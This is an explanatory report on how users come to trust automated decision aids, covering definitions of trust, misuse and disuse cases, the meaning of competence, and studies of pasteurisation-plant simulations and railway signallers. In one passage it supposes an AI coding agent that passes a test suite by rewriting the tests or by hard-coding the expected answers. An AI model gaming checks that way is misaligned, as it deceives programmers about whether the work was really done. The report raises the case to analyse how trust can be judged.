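# Trust in Automated Decision Aids: How Users Judge a System's Competence

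## Decision aids, trust and reliance

A decision aid is a system that gives a person, its user, a recommendation, warning, forecast or answer, which the user may follow or reject. In 2026 some hospitals use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist then decides whether to call the patient back. Someone with a rash may describe it to ChatGPT and ask whether to see a doctor. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A fault alarm in a power station is a much older kind of decision aid.

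When making a decision, the user usually can't tell whether the aid is right. A radiologist, for example, doesn't know whether a marked spot is a tumour, and a mistake in either direction has consequences. The user's attitude towards the aid in this situation is usually called trust. Researchers began to study it in earnest in the 1980s, mostly in aviation, the armed forces, banking and industrial plants, so much of the older literature uses "automation" for the system and "operator" for the user. Automation is the wider term because it also covers machines that act by themselves. The findings are relevant to decision aids wherever the person could have declined the machine's help.

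### What trust means

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. This is one of the most cited definitions. Both conditions matter, because a user who already knew the right answer would not need trust, and neither would one who didn't care about the outcome.

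The definition of trust between people that psychologists use most comes from an older paper about colleagues and managers, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes this willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague, and so appear to trust him, when she doesn't trust him at all but knows that a powerful manager would punish him for harming her.

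The two definitions agree about risk, but one treats trust as a willingness, which already inclines a person to act, and the other as an attitude, which comes a step earlier. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, suggest that automation researchers prefer "attitude" because of theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour.

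Mayer and colleagues also restrict their definition to a party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own, and they base trust on that party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Mammogram software has no will. Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to talk of trusting a machine and that people can only rely on one, as they rely on a chair. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) answer that even if these philosophers are right, whether people in fact treat these systems as things to trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. The rest of this report uses Lee and See's definition, which is more convenient for decision aids because it requires only that the user expect help.

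### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See take the rest of their scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. After reading about the software and working with it for a month, for example, the radiologist has come to believe that it rarely misses a tumour. That belief is information, right or wrong. It leads to trust, which is an attitude of readiness to count on the software. She then forms an intention, such as giving unmarked scans only a quick look. When she does this with a particular scan, her behaviour is reliance, which means following the aid or leaving the task to it.

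Factors other than trust affect both whether a radiologist intends to use the software and whether she acts on that intention. Her intention depends on her trust in the software, how busy she feels, how much effort the software takes to use, how risky the case seems and how confident she is in her own judgement. Practical obstacles can then keep her from acting on it. Lee and See mention people who trust an automated system and mean to use it but don't have time to switch it on, and cases where engaging the system is more trouble than it is worth. A radiologist with forty scans left and an hour to go may rely on software she has doubts about, and another who trusts it fully may never open it because it takes three minutes to load.

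It is risky to infer trust from behaviour. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a data analyst at a bank who had little or no trust in the computer system that supplied most of her information. She had to depend on it anyway, so a log of the system would have shown her as a regular user. But she kept parallel records and reworked most of the calculations by hand, which made a report take almost twice as long as it should have.

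Everett and colleagues find the same gap between stated trust and reliance, in both directions, in recent work on AI. People say they trust a system and then don't use it, sometimes because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet advice from either changed their judgements by about the same amount.

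In practice, belief is harder to separate from attitude than attitude is from behaviour. Many questionnaires that measure trust in AI include questions about whether the system is reliable, which concern a belief, and whether the respondent trusts it, which concern an attitude, and combine the answers into a single score. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate the two, or even that they should. They do note that ratings of a system's ability and ratings of trust don't correlate perfectly, so something besides perceived ability must affect trust ratings. Combining the questions makes it hard to study how far trust depends on beliefs about competence, because a trust score that includes reliability ratings will correlate with those beliefs even if trust itself doesn't depend on them.

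### Misuse and disuse

Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. Both terms are standard and come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Lee and See define misuse slightly more precisely, saying that a person unknowingly violates an assumption on which the automation depends and relies on it where they shouldn't. In disuse, a person rejects capabilities that would have helped.

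Lee and See's example of misuse at sea is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from where it ran aground. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

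About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS receiver's antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using speed and compass heading, with no allowance for wind or current. It indicated the switch with a one-second chirp and some very small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates, and the map on the bridge kept showing the ship on course while wind and sea pushed it west-southwest.

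The officers did have checks. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. An alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same speed and compass readings, the two positions were essentially identical and the alarm stayed silent. The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system that showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the Loran-C and GPS positions.

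On the last evening, what the crew saw from the bridge stopped matching the map. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy, but it was probably one marking a wreck well to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. By the time the ship ran aground, it had been on a wrong course for more than 34 hours without anyone noticing.

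It would be too easy to call these officers credulous. The system had worked well for three and a half years. They also had a belief about how it failed: when GPS data went bad, the radar map jumped about and the alarm sounded. That had been true of the failures they knew, and this failure was of another kind. Nor does the NTSB leave the blame with them. It names their overreliance as part of the probable cause, together with the second officer's failure to act on the cues, the cruise line's poor training and faults in the design of the bridge system. (That system steered the ship as well as showing its position, so it was more than a decision aid. The part that matters here is the displayed position, which the officers were free to check.)

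Lee and See illustrate disuse with the paper mills that Zuboff studied for a 1988 book, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. These operators had learned their trade through their senses. Lee and See quote one who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who said of the computerised plant, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, recounts how workers at the pulp mills wondered what the symbols on their screens really meant and what pressing a button did. Some began using closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk.

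They no longer had the evidence they had once used to judge the process, so they had no independent way to judge the machine. That probably explains part of the refusal. But reactions varied. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, another review of the book, describes some workers who depended on a machine they didn't trust and others who learned to rely on it completely. Lee and See also don't estimate how much the controllers would have gained, so the case is better evidence that people refuse automation than of what they lose by refusing it.

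Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse also has a more ordinary cause, false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in one per cent of the hours without a fault. It will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. Users will learn to ignore this alarm even though it is 99 per cent accurate by one reasonable measure.

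Some people refuse to use a decision aid for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Zuboff's 1981 paper describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had used it. They felt it intruded on the part of their job that required thought, and one asked why he should let it do his thinking for him. This was disuse in the strict sense only if the system would have improved the analysts' work, and we can't tell from the story whether it would have.

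Experiments can show whether people rely on an aid too much or too little, because the experimenter knows how good the aid is. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in some 200 photographs, each shown for about three quarters of a second, with help from a program that answered "present" or "absent". In one set of studies, the students gave their own answer before they saw the program's. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the program's would count on ten randomly picked photographs, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the program was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers, a form of disuse that meant they could expect to earn less. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of these experiments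 said they chose as they did because they trusted the program less than themselves.

The pattern reversed when the program's answer came first. Students were wrong on 27 per cent of the photographs that the program got wrong, and on 13 per cent of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as more misuse than disuse. That interpretation is uncertain because some of the photographs the program got wrong may have been hard for anyone, and the students might have missed those soldiers unaided.

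This measure also doesn't match the definition behind it. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on the aid when ignoring it would have served the user better. If a student's program is right 90 per cent of the time, she does worse alone, and she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then be wrong on every photograph the program gets wrong, and the measure will count each of those errors as misuse. She could do better only if she knew something about which photographs the program tends to get wrong.

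Users rarely have that kind of knowledge, and they can't get it by inspecting the system. A radiologist, for example, will not read the software's code, and doing so would tell her very little about the next scan. Zuboff observed in 1981 that a small group of experts designs such a system, and that any single user is likely to understand little of its workings or the rules built into it. She added that its output becomes hard to challenge without some independent point of reference. Lee and See similarly argue that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical.

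## What competence means and what it is not

Competence is how well an aid does a given kind of task, under given conditions, by a given standard. Perceived competence is what a user believes about the aid's competence, such as a radiologist's belief that her software rarely misses a tumour, and it may be wrong. Calling an aid competent isn't very informative without naming the task, the conditions and the standard, because a change in any of them can turn a good aid into a poor one even when the program stays the same.

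Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, give the example of a person who repeatedly sees a chatbot write excellent poetry and concludes that it is highly competent. It may be highly competent at poetry, but the poems are little evidence of whether it can tell a harmless rash from a dangerous one.

Conditions matter because an aid is usually better at some cases than at others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mammogram software is right on 95 per cent of scans of fatty breast tissue and 70 per cent of scans of dense tissue, where tumours are harder to see. At a clinic where four in five scans show fatty tissue, it is right on 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent of all scans. At a clinic where two in five do, it is right on 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 per cent. The software's competence on each type of scan is the same at both clinics, but its average accuracy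 depends on which patients come in. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* is a more extreme example, since it was accurate only while it had satellite signals.

The choice of standard can even reverse a comparison between two aids. Suppose that ten women in a thousand have cancer, and that the software marks nine of their scans and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. It is right 900 times. A useless program that never marks anything is right 990 times, so it is more accurate. But if a missed cancer counts as a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the software's errors add up to 199 (100 for the one missed cancer and 99 for the false alarms), and the useless program's add up to 1,000. Judging which aid is more competent therefore requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

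### Where the idea comes from

Automation researchers took their idea of competence from work on trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1983 that trust consists of expectations, which Jieun Lee summarises in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). People expect persistence, meaning that the natural and moral order will continue much as before. They expect technical competence from others in their roles, as a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. They also expect fiduciary responsibility, meaning that people with a duty to put someone else's interests first will do so. A patient may think her surgeon highly skilled and still suspect that he recommends operations for the fee.

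Two years later the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described how trust grows in close relationships. At first, one partner finds the other's behaviour predictable. Then she comes to trust him as a person, not just particular things he does, because she sees him as dependable. Finally she has faith, which is confidence that he will be caring even in situations for which their past offers no evidence. Lee and See note a similar progression in Zuboff's 1988 book, where workers' trust in new technology depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how it operated, and finally on faith.

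Muir combined the two schemes in papers of 1987 and 1994 and applied them to machines. Her table, which Lee reproduces, has Barber's expectations as rows and the stages of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna as columns. In simplified form, and with only the physical part of persistence, it looks like this:

| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
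| Persistence | Events obey natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will stay constant |
| Technical competence | The machine behaves predictably | The machine is dependable by nature | The machine will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine consistently behaves responsibly | The machine is responsible by nature | The machine will go on being responsible |

The table's rows describe what a user expects, and its columns describe the user's reasons for expecting it. On this reading, predictability is an early kind of evidence for competence rather than a rival to it. The wording of the competence row obscures this because none of its cells mentions skill, and a machine that always did the same wrong thing would satisfy the first cell.

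Mayer and colleagues use the term "ability" where Barber uses "competence". Ability covers the skills and characteristics that let a party have an effect in a particular domain, so someone may have it in one domain and lack it in another. They distinguish it from integrity, which means keeping to principles the trusting person finds acceptable, and benevolence, which means having motives in line with that person's.

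Lee and See then sorted these and many other lists under three headings that suit machines better. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far, and this is where they put competence. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. Purpose is why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The main correspondences are as follows:

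| Lee and See | Barber | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Technical competence | Predictability | Ability |
| Process | Persistence | Dependability | Integrity |
| Purpose | Fiduciary responsibility | Faith | Benevolence |

Technical competence and ability are close to synonyms, and fiduciary responsibility is at least closely related to benevolence. The terms in the process row are less alike. It is hard to see what the persistence of the natural order has in common with a colleague's integrity, or what either has in common with a suitable algorithm. Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but they put it under process when they classify a 1967 study by Jennings. They also put reliability under performance and consistency under process, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech.

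Lee and See's sorting also loses combinations that Muir's table allows. Muir's table crosses Barber's expectations with the stages of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, so a user can hold any of the expectations on any of the grounds the stages describe. Lee and See map both sets onto the same headings, which pairs each expectation with only one of the grounds. Technical competence is paired with predictability, so the combination of technical competence with faith has no obvious place. Muir took faith in a machine to mean an expectation that it will perform in future situations that go beyond the evidence of its past behaviour. Users of decision aids need that expectation constantly, because each new scan is one the software has not seen.

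Lee and See allow that users can reason from one ground for trust to another. A user who watches an aid perform can infer something about how it works, and one who understands how it works can estimate how well it will perform. Process and purpose can therefore be evidence about competence as well as separate grounds for trust, which is one reason people confuse them with competence.

### Telling competence from its neighbours

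Much of the confusion comes from the word "reliable". An engineer may mean that a device seldom breaks down, but in many experiments on trust, "reliability" is the percentage of an aid's answers that are correct, which is a measure of competence. Software that never crashes can still miss tumours, and software that detects them accurately may often be out of service. The autopilot of the *Royal Majesty* never broke down, but it steered by positions that were miles off.

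The difference between predictability and competence is easiest to see with a pump. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and their trust rested mainly on perceived competence. Lee reprogrammed the simulation for a replication with students. In the plant, a pump sends raw milk to a heater. Milk that reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, hotter milk burns, and cooler milk recirculates. The operator can set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

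In some of Lee's sessions the pump delivered exactly the flow requested. In others it always delivered 10 per cent more. In a third set it delivered a random amount that was right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the target. If an operator asks for a flow of 100, the pump with the constant error always delivers 110. The erratic pump delivers between 98 and 102 about two thirds of the time, and rarely less than 96 or more than 104. A common measure of error is the average squared distance from the target, which equals the square of the average error plus the variance. This is 10² + 0 = 100 for the constant-error pump and 0 + 2² = 4 for the erratic one. The constant-error pump is therefore much worse at delivering the requested flow, even though its output is perfectly predictable.

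Predictability is still useful. An operator who has worked out the constant error can ask for 91 and get almost exactly 100, which is closer than the erratic pump usually gets. But the improvement comes from the operator's knowledge, and the pump is no more competent than before. Lee's students probably didn't fully correct for the error, since they pasteurised a smaller share of the milk with the constant-error pump (about 91 per cent) than with the erratic one (about 95 per cent).

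In some sessions, Lee also altered the display to show a flow 10 per cent higher than the real one. An operator who asks for 100 and sees 110 therefore can't tell from the screen whether the pump or the display is faulty. To judge the pump's competence, she would need other evidence, such as how fast the vat is emptying.

An aid that answers questions can also be erratic. One chatbot might answer 80 per cent of medical questions correctly because it has an 80 per cent chance of being right each time someone asks any question. Another might always get the same 80 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong. Their average competence is the same. A user of the erratic chatbot can ask three times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 90 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. Real chatbots' errors probably aren't fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.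 Asking the consistent chatbot again is useless and may even be harmful, because the repeated answer looks like confirmation, so its user needs to know which questions it gets wrong.

Understandability is also distinct from competence. A rule of calling back every woman over sixty is easy to understand but would be a very poor way to find cancer. The marks made by modern mammogram software may be useful even though hardly anyone could explain a particular one. Lee and See expect users to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving their goals. Only the judgment of capability concerns competence, though understanding may help a user make it. For example, a radiologist who knows that the software learned from one manufacturer's scanners has a reason to doubt it on another's, even before it makes a mistake there.

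Good intent is harder to separate from competence because it affects which task the aid is doing. Suppose a shop's website recommends kettles using a program that predicts very accurately which kettle will earn the shop the most from each visitor. The program is highly competent at the shop's task, but it will do well at finding a visitor the best kettle for her money only where her interests and the shop's coincide. We could call the program competent but ill-intentioned, or not very competent at what she wants. She gets the same kettle either way, but the description in terms of intent is more useful to her because it indicates the direction of the errors. She should be most sceptical when the shop makes a large profit on the kettle it recommends.

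The kettle website also shows a weakness in the purpose heading. Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people use automation within the designers' intent, and the visitor is using the website exactly as its designers hoped. But they also say that purpose corresponds to benevolence, a positive orientation towards the person trusting, and the website does badly by that standard. The two readings give different results when whoever built the aid profits from the user's mistakes. In a paper mill they would usually agree, because the designer and the operator both want good paper.

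Even a result that passes the user's check can be poor evidence that an AI agent, a program that carries out a job over many steps, is competent. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair faulty software and accepts the repair if the software passes a set of tests. The programmer sees a pass whether the agent repairs the fault, rewrites the tests, or adds code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

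Suppose the agent can repair 60 of 100 faults and cheats on half of the other 40. It will pass 80 times, and a quarter of those passes will come from cheating. If it cheated on all 40, it would pass every time, and so would an agent that could repair only ten faults and cheated on the other 90. The programmer could then learn nothing about competence from a perfect score. Finding a cheat doesn't prove a lack of skill either, because the agent may have cheated on a fault it could repair. Here the programmer has to look at process, meaning how the agent got its result, before she can learn anything about its skill.

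### How questionnaires ask about competence

Lee's questionnaire, a Japanese translation of Muir and Moray's, has separate questions for many of these ideas. The students answered each one by marking a 100-millimetre line. One of the competence questions, "To what extent does it produce the requested flow rates?", is good because it names the task and the standard. The predictability question is whether the student can predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment. A student who had understood the constant-error pump could give it a high mark for predictability and a low one for competence.

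Other questions are harder to tell apart. The responsibility question, which comes from Barber's fiduciary responsibility, asks how far the pump performs the task it was designed to do and maintains the volume of milk in the system. This is nearly the same as asking about competence, perhaps inevitably, since a pump has no interests to put before the operator's. The students' ratings of competence and responsibility had a correlation of 0.79 over all sessions and 0.97 in one condition (1 would be a perfect match). Only nine students took part, and each rated the pump many times, so part of the match may reflect a habit of marking everything high or everything low.

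The questions about trust also involve competence. One of them is "To what extent do you trust the pump to respond accurately?" A student could hardly answer it without considering how competent she thinks the pump is. The dependability question, about whether she can count on the pump to do its job, is nearly a question about whether she trusts it.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that some questionnaires about AI measure a system's perceived capability and benevolence instead of trust itself. They report that AI researchers most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, published in 2000, which has seven positive statements and five negative ones. Many researchers change the wording to suit their study, for example by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence", and few check that the altered version still measures the same thing.

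Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and one of the two systems performed badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one made mistakes such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The difference between good and bad performance accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in trust scores. The scale therefore responds strongly to competence, at least when the incompetence is this blatant. This doesn't show that the scale measures anything beyond perceived competence, because asking people whether the chatbot was any good would surely have produced a large difference too.

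Two separate scores, for trust and distrust, fitted the same data better than the single score that the scale's creators had proposed, though the two-score version still missed one of the study's targets for a good fit. A researcher who averages responses to all twelve statements may therefore be mixing a low opinion of a system with active wariness of it. A person can have one without the other. For example, a driver may think a satnav is bad but harmless.

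Another approach is to score competence and good intent separately. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, describes a scale that separates performance (ability and reliability) from morality (honesty, integrity and benevolence). Trust, as defined for the scale, can rest on either or both, so a person may trust a robot purely because it is good at its job. The scale could distinguish an honest adviser from the kettle website. It is less suited to the pump that always delivers 10 per cent too much. A user might rate the pump very reliable but not very able, and a researcher who reported only the performance score would hide that difference by averaging the two ratings.

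## Is competence the main basis of trust?

Most laboratory researchers have concluded that users trust an aid mainly because they think it is competent. The evidence usually comes from studies in which users rate an aid on qualities such as competence, predictability and good intent, and also rate how much they trust it. If the competence ratings predict the trust ratings best, researchers call competence the main basis of trust. These competence ratings measure how competent users think the aid is, and they could predict trust even if perceived competence didn't cause it.

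### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known study of this kind is Muir and Moray's experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to Lee, the original operators were six male engineering students who trained for at least seven sessions and could earn a bonus. They had to pasteurise as much raw milk as possible. In Lee's version, the user also adjusts the heater by hand and has to watch the level in the main vat, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry.

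The experimenters varied the pump's control of the flow and its display independently. Each was accurate, wrong by a constant amount or erratic, which gave nine versions of the plant.

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust rested mainly on perceived competence, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. For example, a display might show the wrong flow while the vat stays level and the milk is heated properly. The operators weren't necessarily being unreasonable, since a harmless error is still evidence about the machine's competence and the next error might matter.

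Operators who distrusted one function of a component also came to trust its other function less, so a bad display could make them doubt the pump's control of the flow. Their distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component or to other systems. Lee left the valve that sorted the heated milk out of the new questionnaire because Muir and Moray had found no significant effect on trust in it. We would expect this limited spread if trust rests on competence, because a faulty pump is evidence about the pump but little evidence about the valve. A general dislike of automation would probably have spread further.

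Trust also correlated with behaviour. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less, and preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it.

One result fits less well with the idea that competence is the main basis of trust. Lee reports that Muir and Moray's operators trusted the accurate pump most, the pump with the constant error less, and the erratic pump least. But in Lee's version, the erratic pump comes much closer to the requested flow than the constant-error pump does. If the errors in the original study were similar in size to those in Lee's version, the operators trusted the erratic pump less even though it was more accurate than the constant-error pump. They may have misjudged its competence, or they may have valued predictability for its own sake, since an operator can correct for a constant error.

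### Competence or responsibility?

Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and analysed the ratings of the nine who did not let the plant crash. This time trust followed ratings of responsibility more closely than ratings of competence. Responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in trust (R² = 0.76) and competence for 62 per cent. This means that predicting each trust rating from the responsibility rating, instead of always guessing the average, cuts the average squared error by 76 per cent.

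*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) appears to report the same experiment. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the article as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*. For competence, "failed" is probably too strong, because the two questions the students answered are so alike.

Both questions are about whether the pump does what it was designed to do, and they differ only in the task. The competence question mentions producing the requested flow, which is the pump's immediate job. The responsibility question mentions keeping the right amount of milk in the vat, which is part of what that job is for. The simplest reading of Lee's result is that trust followed competence at the task the students cared about more, which is understandable because an empty vat ended the run.

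Interviews from a later experiment support this reading. Lee asked eleven students what mattered most to their trust in the pump. Seven said a high score, and for all seven, trust correlated more closely with responsibility than with competence. The other four said understanding how the plant worked, and trust correlated more closely with competence for two of them and with responsibility for the other two. The first experiment hints at a similar pattern, though its groups of three are too small to prove much. Trust followed competence more closely among the three students who ran the pump only by hand, and responsibility more closely among the three who left it on automatic throughout. A student who types in a flow rate has a reason to check whether the pump delivers it, while one who leaves the pump on automatic is more likely to notice whether the vat stays full.

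We can also work out roughly how much the two ratings overlap. They correlated at 0.79, so a prediction of trust from both together would have an R² of about

(0.62 + 0.76 − 2 × 0.79 × √(0.62 × 0.76)) / (1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.79.

Responsibility therefore adds about 17 percentage points to what competence accounts for alone, and competence adds about 3 to what responsibility accounts for alone. Either rating could account for the remaining 59 points. With this much overlap, chance differences in wording or sampling can determine which rating does better. In Muir and Moray's study, responsibility did better in only one of the nine versions of the plant, the one with a constant pump error and an erratic display. In Lee's first experiment, competence did better only in that version. There is no obvious psychological reason for this reversal.

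Lee repeated the plant experiment with twelve engineering undergraduates and analysed the data from ten. Responsibility was the better predictor in seven of the nine versions. These students did only one run with each version, though, so each comparison rests on ten ratings.

The average trust ratings are more informative than comparing the two questions. The table shows overall trust in the pump on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged from Lee's figures for each version of the plant.

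| Version of the plant | First experiment | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pump | 80 | 81 |
| Pump with constant error | 76 | 76 |
| Erratic pump | 80 | 81 |
| Honest display | 83 | 84 |
| Display with constant error | 79 | 80 |
| Erratic display | 75 | 75 |

In both experiments the students trusted the constant-error pump least, and it was also the least competent. This is the order we would expect if trust followed competence, and it differs from the order in Muir and Moray's study. But the differences between the pumps were not statistically significant, and the students were not very good at diagnosing the faults. After the first experiment, nine of the twelve said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't tell errors in the pump from errors in its display.

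The display had a clearer effect. Among the engineering students, an erratic display also lowered trust in the pump's control, from 81 to 69, although the display didn't affect what the pump delivered. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread in a similar way within a component. Users can reasonably doubt both the display and the pump's control when the screen doesn't show which is at fault. They can therefore judge the pump less competent even when its actual competence hasn't changed.

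The replications do disagree with Muir and Moray about which quality best predicts trust early on. Muir and Moray found that faith predicted it best at first, then dependability, then predictability. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which dependability was the best early predictor, and predictability and faith mattered later. Lee and colleagues found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. The research teams overlap, and some of the data probably do too, so these results are not fully independent.

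Dependability's success in predicting trust is also less informative than it looks, because the question about dependability is so similar to a question about trust. After the students in Lee's first experiment first used the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in trust, compared with 42 per cent for predictability and 45 per cent for faith. Given such a high figure and only nine students, the students most likely took the two questions to mean the same thing.

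### Are trust and perceived competence the same thing?

A sceptic could say the same about competence. If trusting a pump just means thinking it works well, then people who think it works well trust it by definition.

One way to answer this question is to change the aid's competence and see whether trust changes. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. On each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send, based on how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of each factor varied from mission to mission. A decision aid recommended one vehicle, and participants could accept the advice or choose the other. After each mission, they learned whether the aid had been right.

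The aid was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for half the participants and on 90 per cent for the other half. It counted as reliable only if the information behind its recommendation was accurate too. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.30 with the worse aid and 3.14 with the better one. The gap was 1.07 standard deviations among participants who saw less of the aid's working and 1.27 among those who saw more, which is a very large effect for psychology. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random user of the better aid would report more trust than a random user of the worse aid about four times out of five.

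The experimenters also told participants in advance that the aid was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", so we can't attribute the whole difference to the aid's record. This hardly matters for the present question, because the description and the record are both information about competence, and changing that information changed trust.

The trust questionnaire may have simply measured how good users thought the aid was. Behaviour is less open to this objection, because following advice is not the same as thinking it good. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) combined the results of 104 articles on trust in AI, published up to April 2023, in a meta-analysis. The AI system's performance had an average correlation of 0.28 with trust as an attitude and 0.14 with trust as behaviour, such as relying on the system's suggestions.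 The uncertainty range for the behavioural correlation was 0.08 to 0.19, which excludes zero.

So competence does affect more than the way people fill in questionnaires. But the weaker link with behaviour suggests that overlapping questions may inflate some of the very high correlations between ratings. (They are unlikely to be the only reason for the difference, since workload and self-confidence also affect what people do.)

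### When everyone agrees about competence

How much of the difference in trust competence accounts for also depends on how much competence varies. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variance in trust. With two groups of equal size, the share is approximately

(half the gap)² / ((half the gap)² + the variance within groups).

The gap in trust between the groups was 0.84 and the standard deviation within groups was about 0.72, so reliability accounted for 0.42² / (0.42² + 0.72²), or 25 per cent, of the variance in trust. If the two aids had been reliable 65 and 70 per cent of the time, and trust had changed in proportion, the gap would have been about 0.17 and reliability would have accounted for only 1 per cent of the variance, even though participants cared about competence just as much.

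This helps to explain a field study that seems to contradict the laboratory work. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which trains go first when some are late. It acts by itself, but a signaller can block it on a section of track or set a route before it does. In each 90-minute session, the researchers recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds, and afterwards they gave him a questionnaire.

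Some signallers intervened during only 1 per cent of the session and others during as much as 19 per cent, even though the traffic at any one workstation was nearly the same each time. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less reported more trust in ARS and agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three questions about competence.

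Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems. They may be right, but the signallers differed little in their views of ARS's competence. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, and they strongly rejected the idea that it performed well when services were disrupted. A belief that everyone shares can't explain why some people intervene more often than others, however much it matters to each of them. If ARS had often sent trains the wrong way on one of the workstations, competence would probably have mattered a great deal.

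The statistics are also fragile. Comparing answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity takes 57 tests, and about three of these would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. Balfe and colleagues found nine, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, though it may explain some. One of the nine was "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to", which they classify as a question about reliability. It closely resembles the question Lee used for responsibility, and could just as naturally be called a question about competence.

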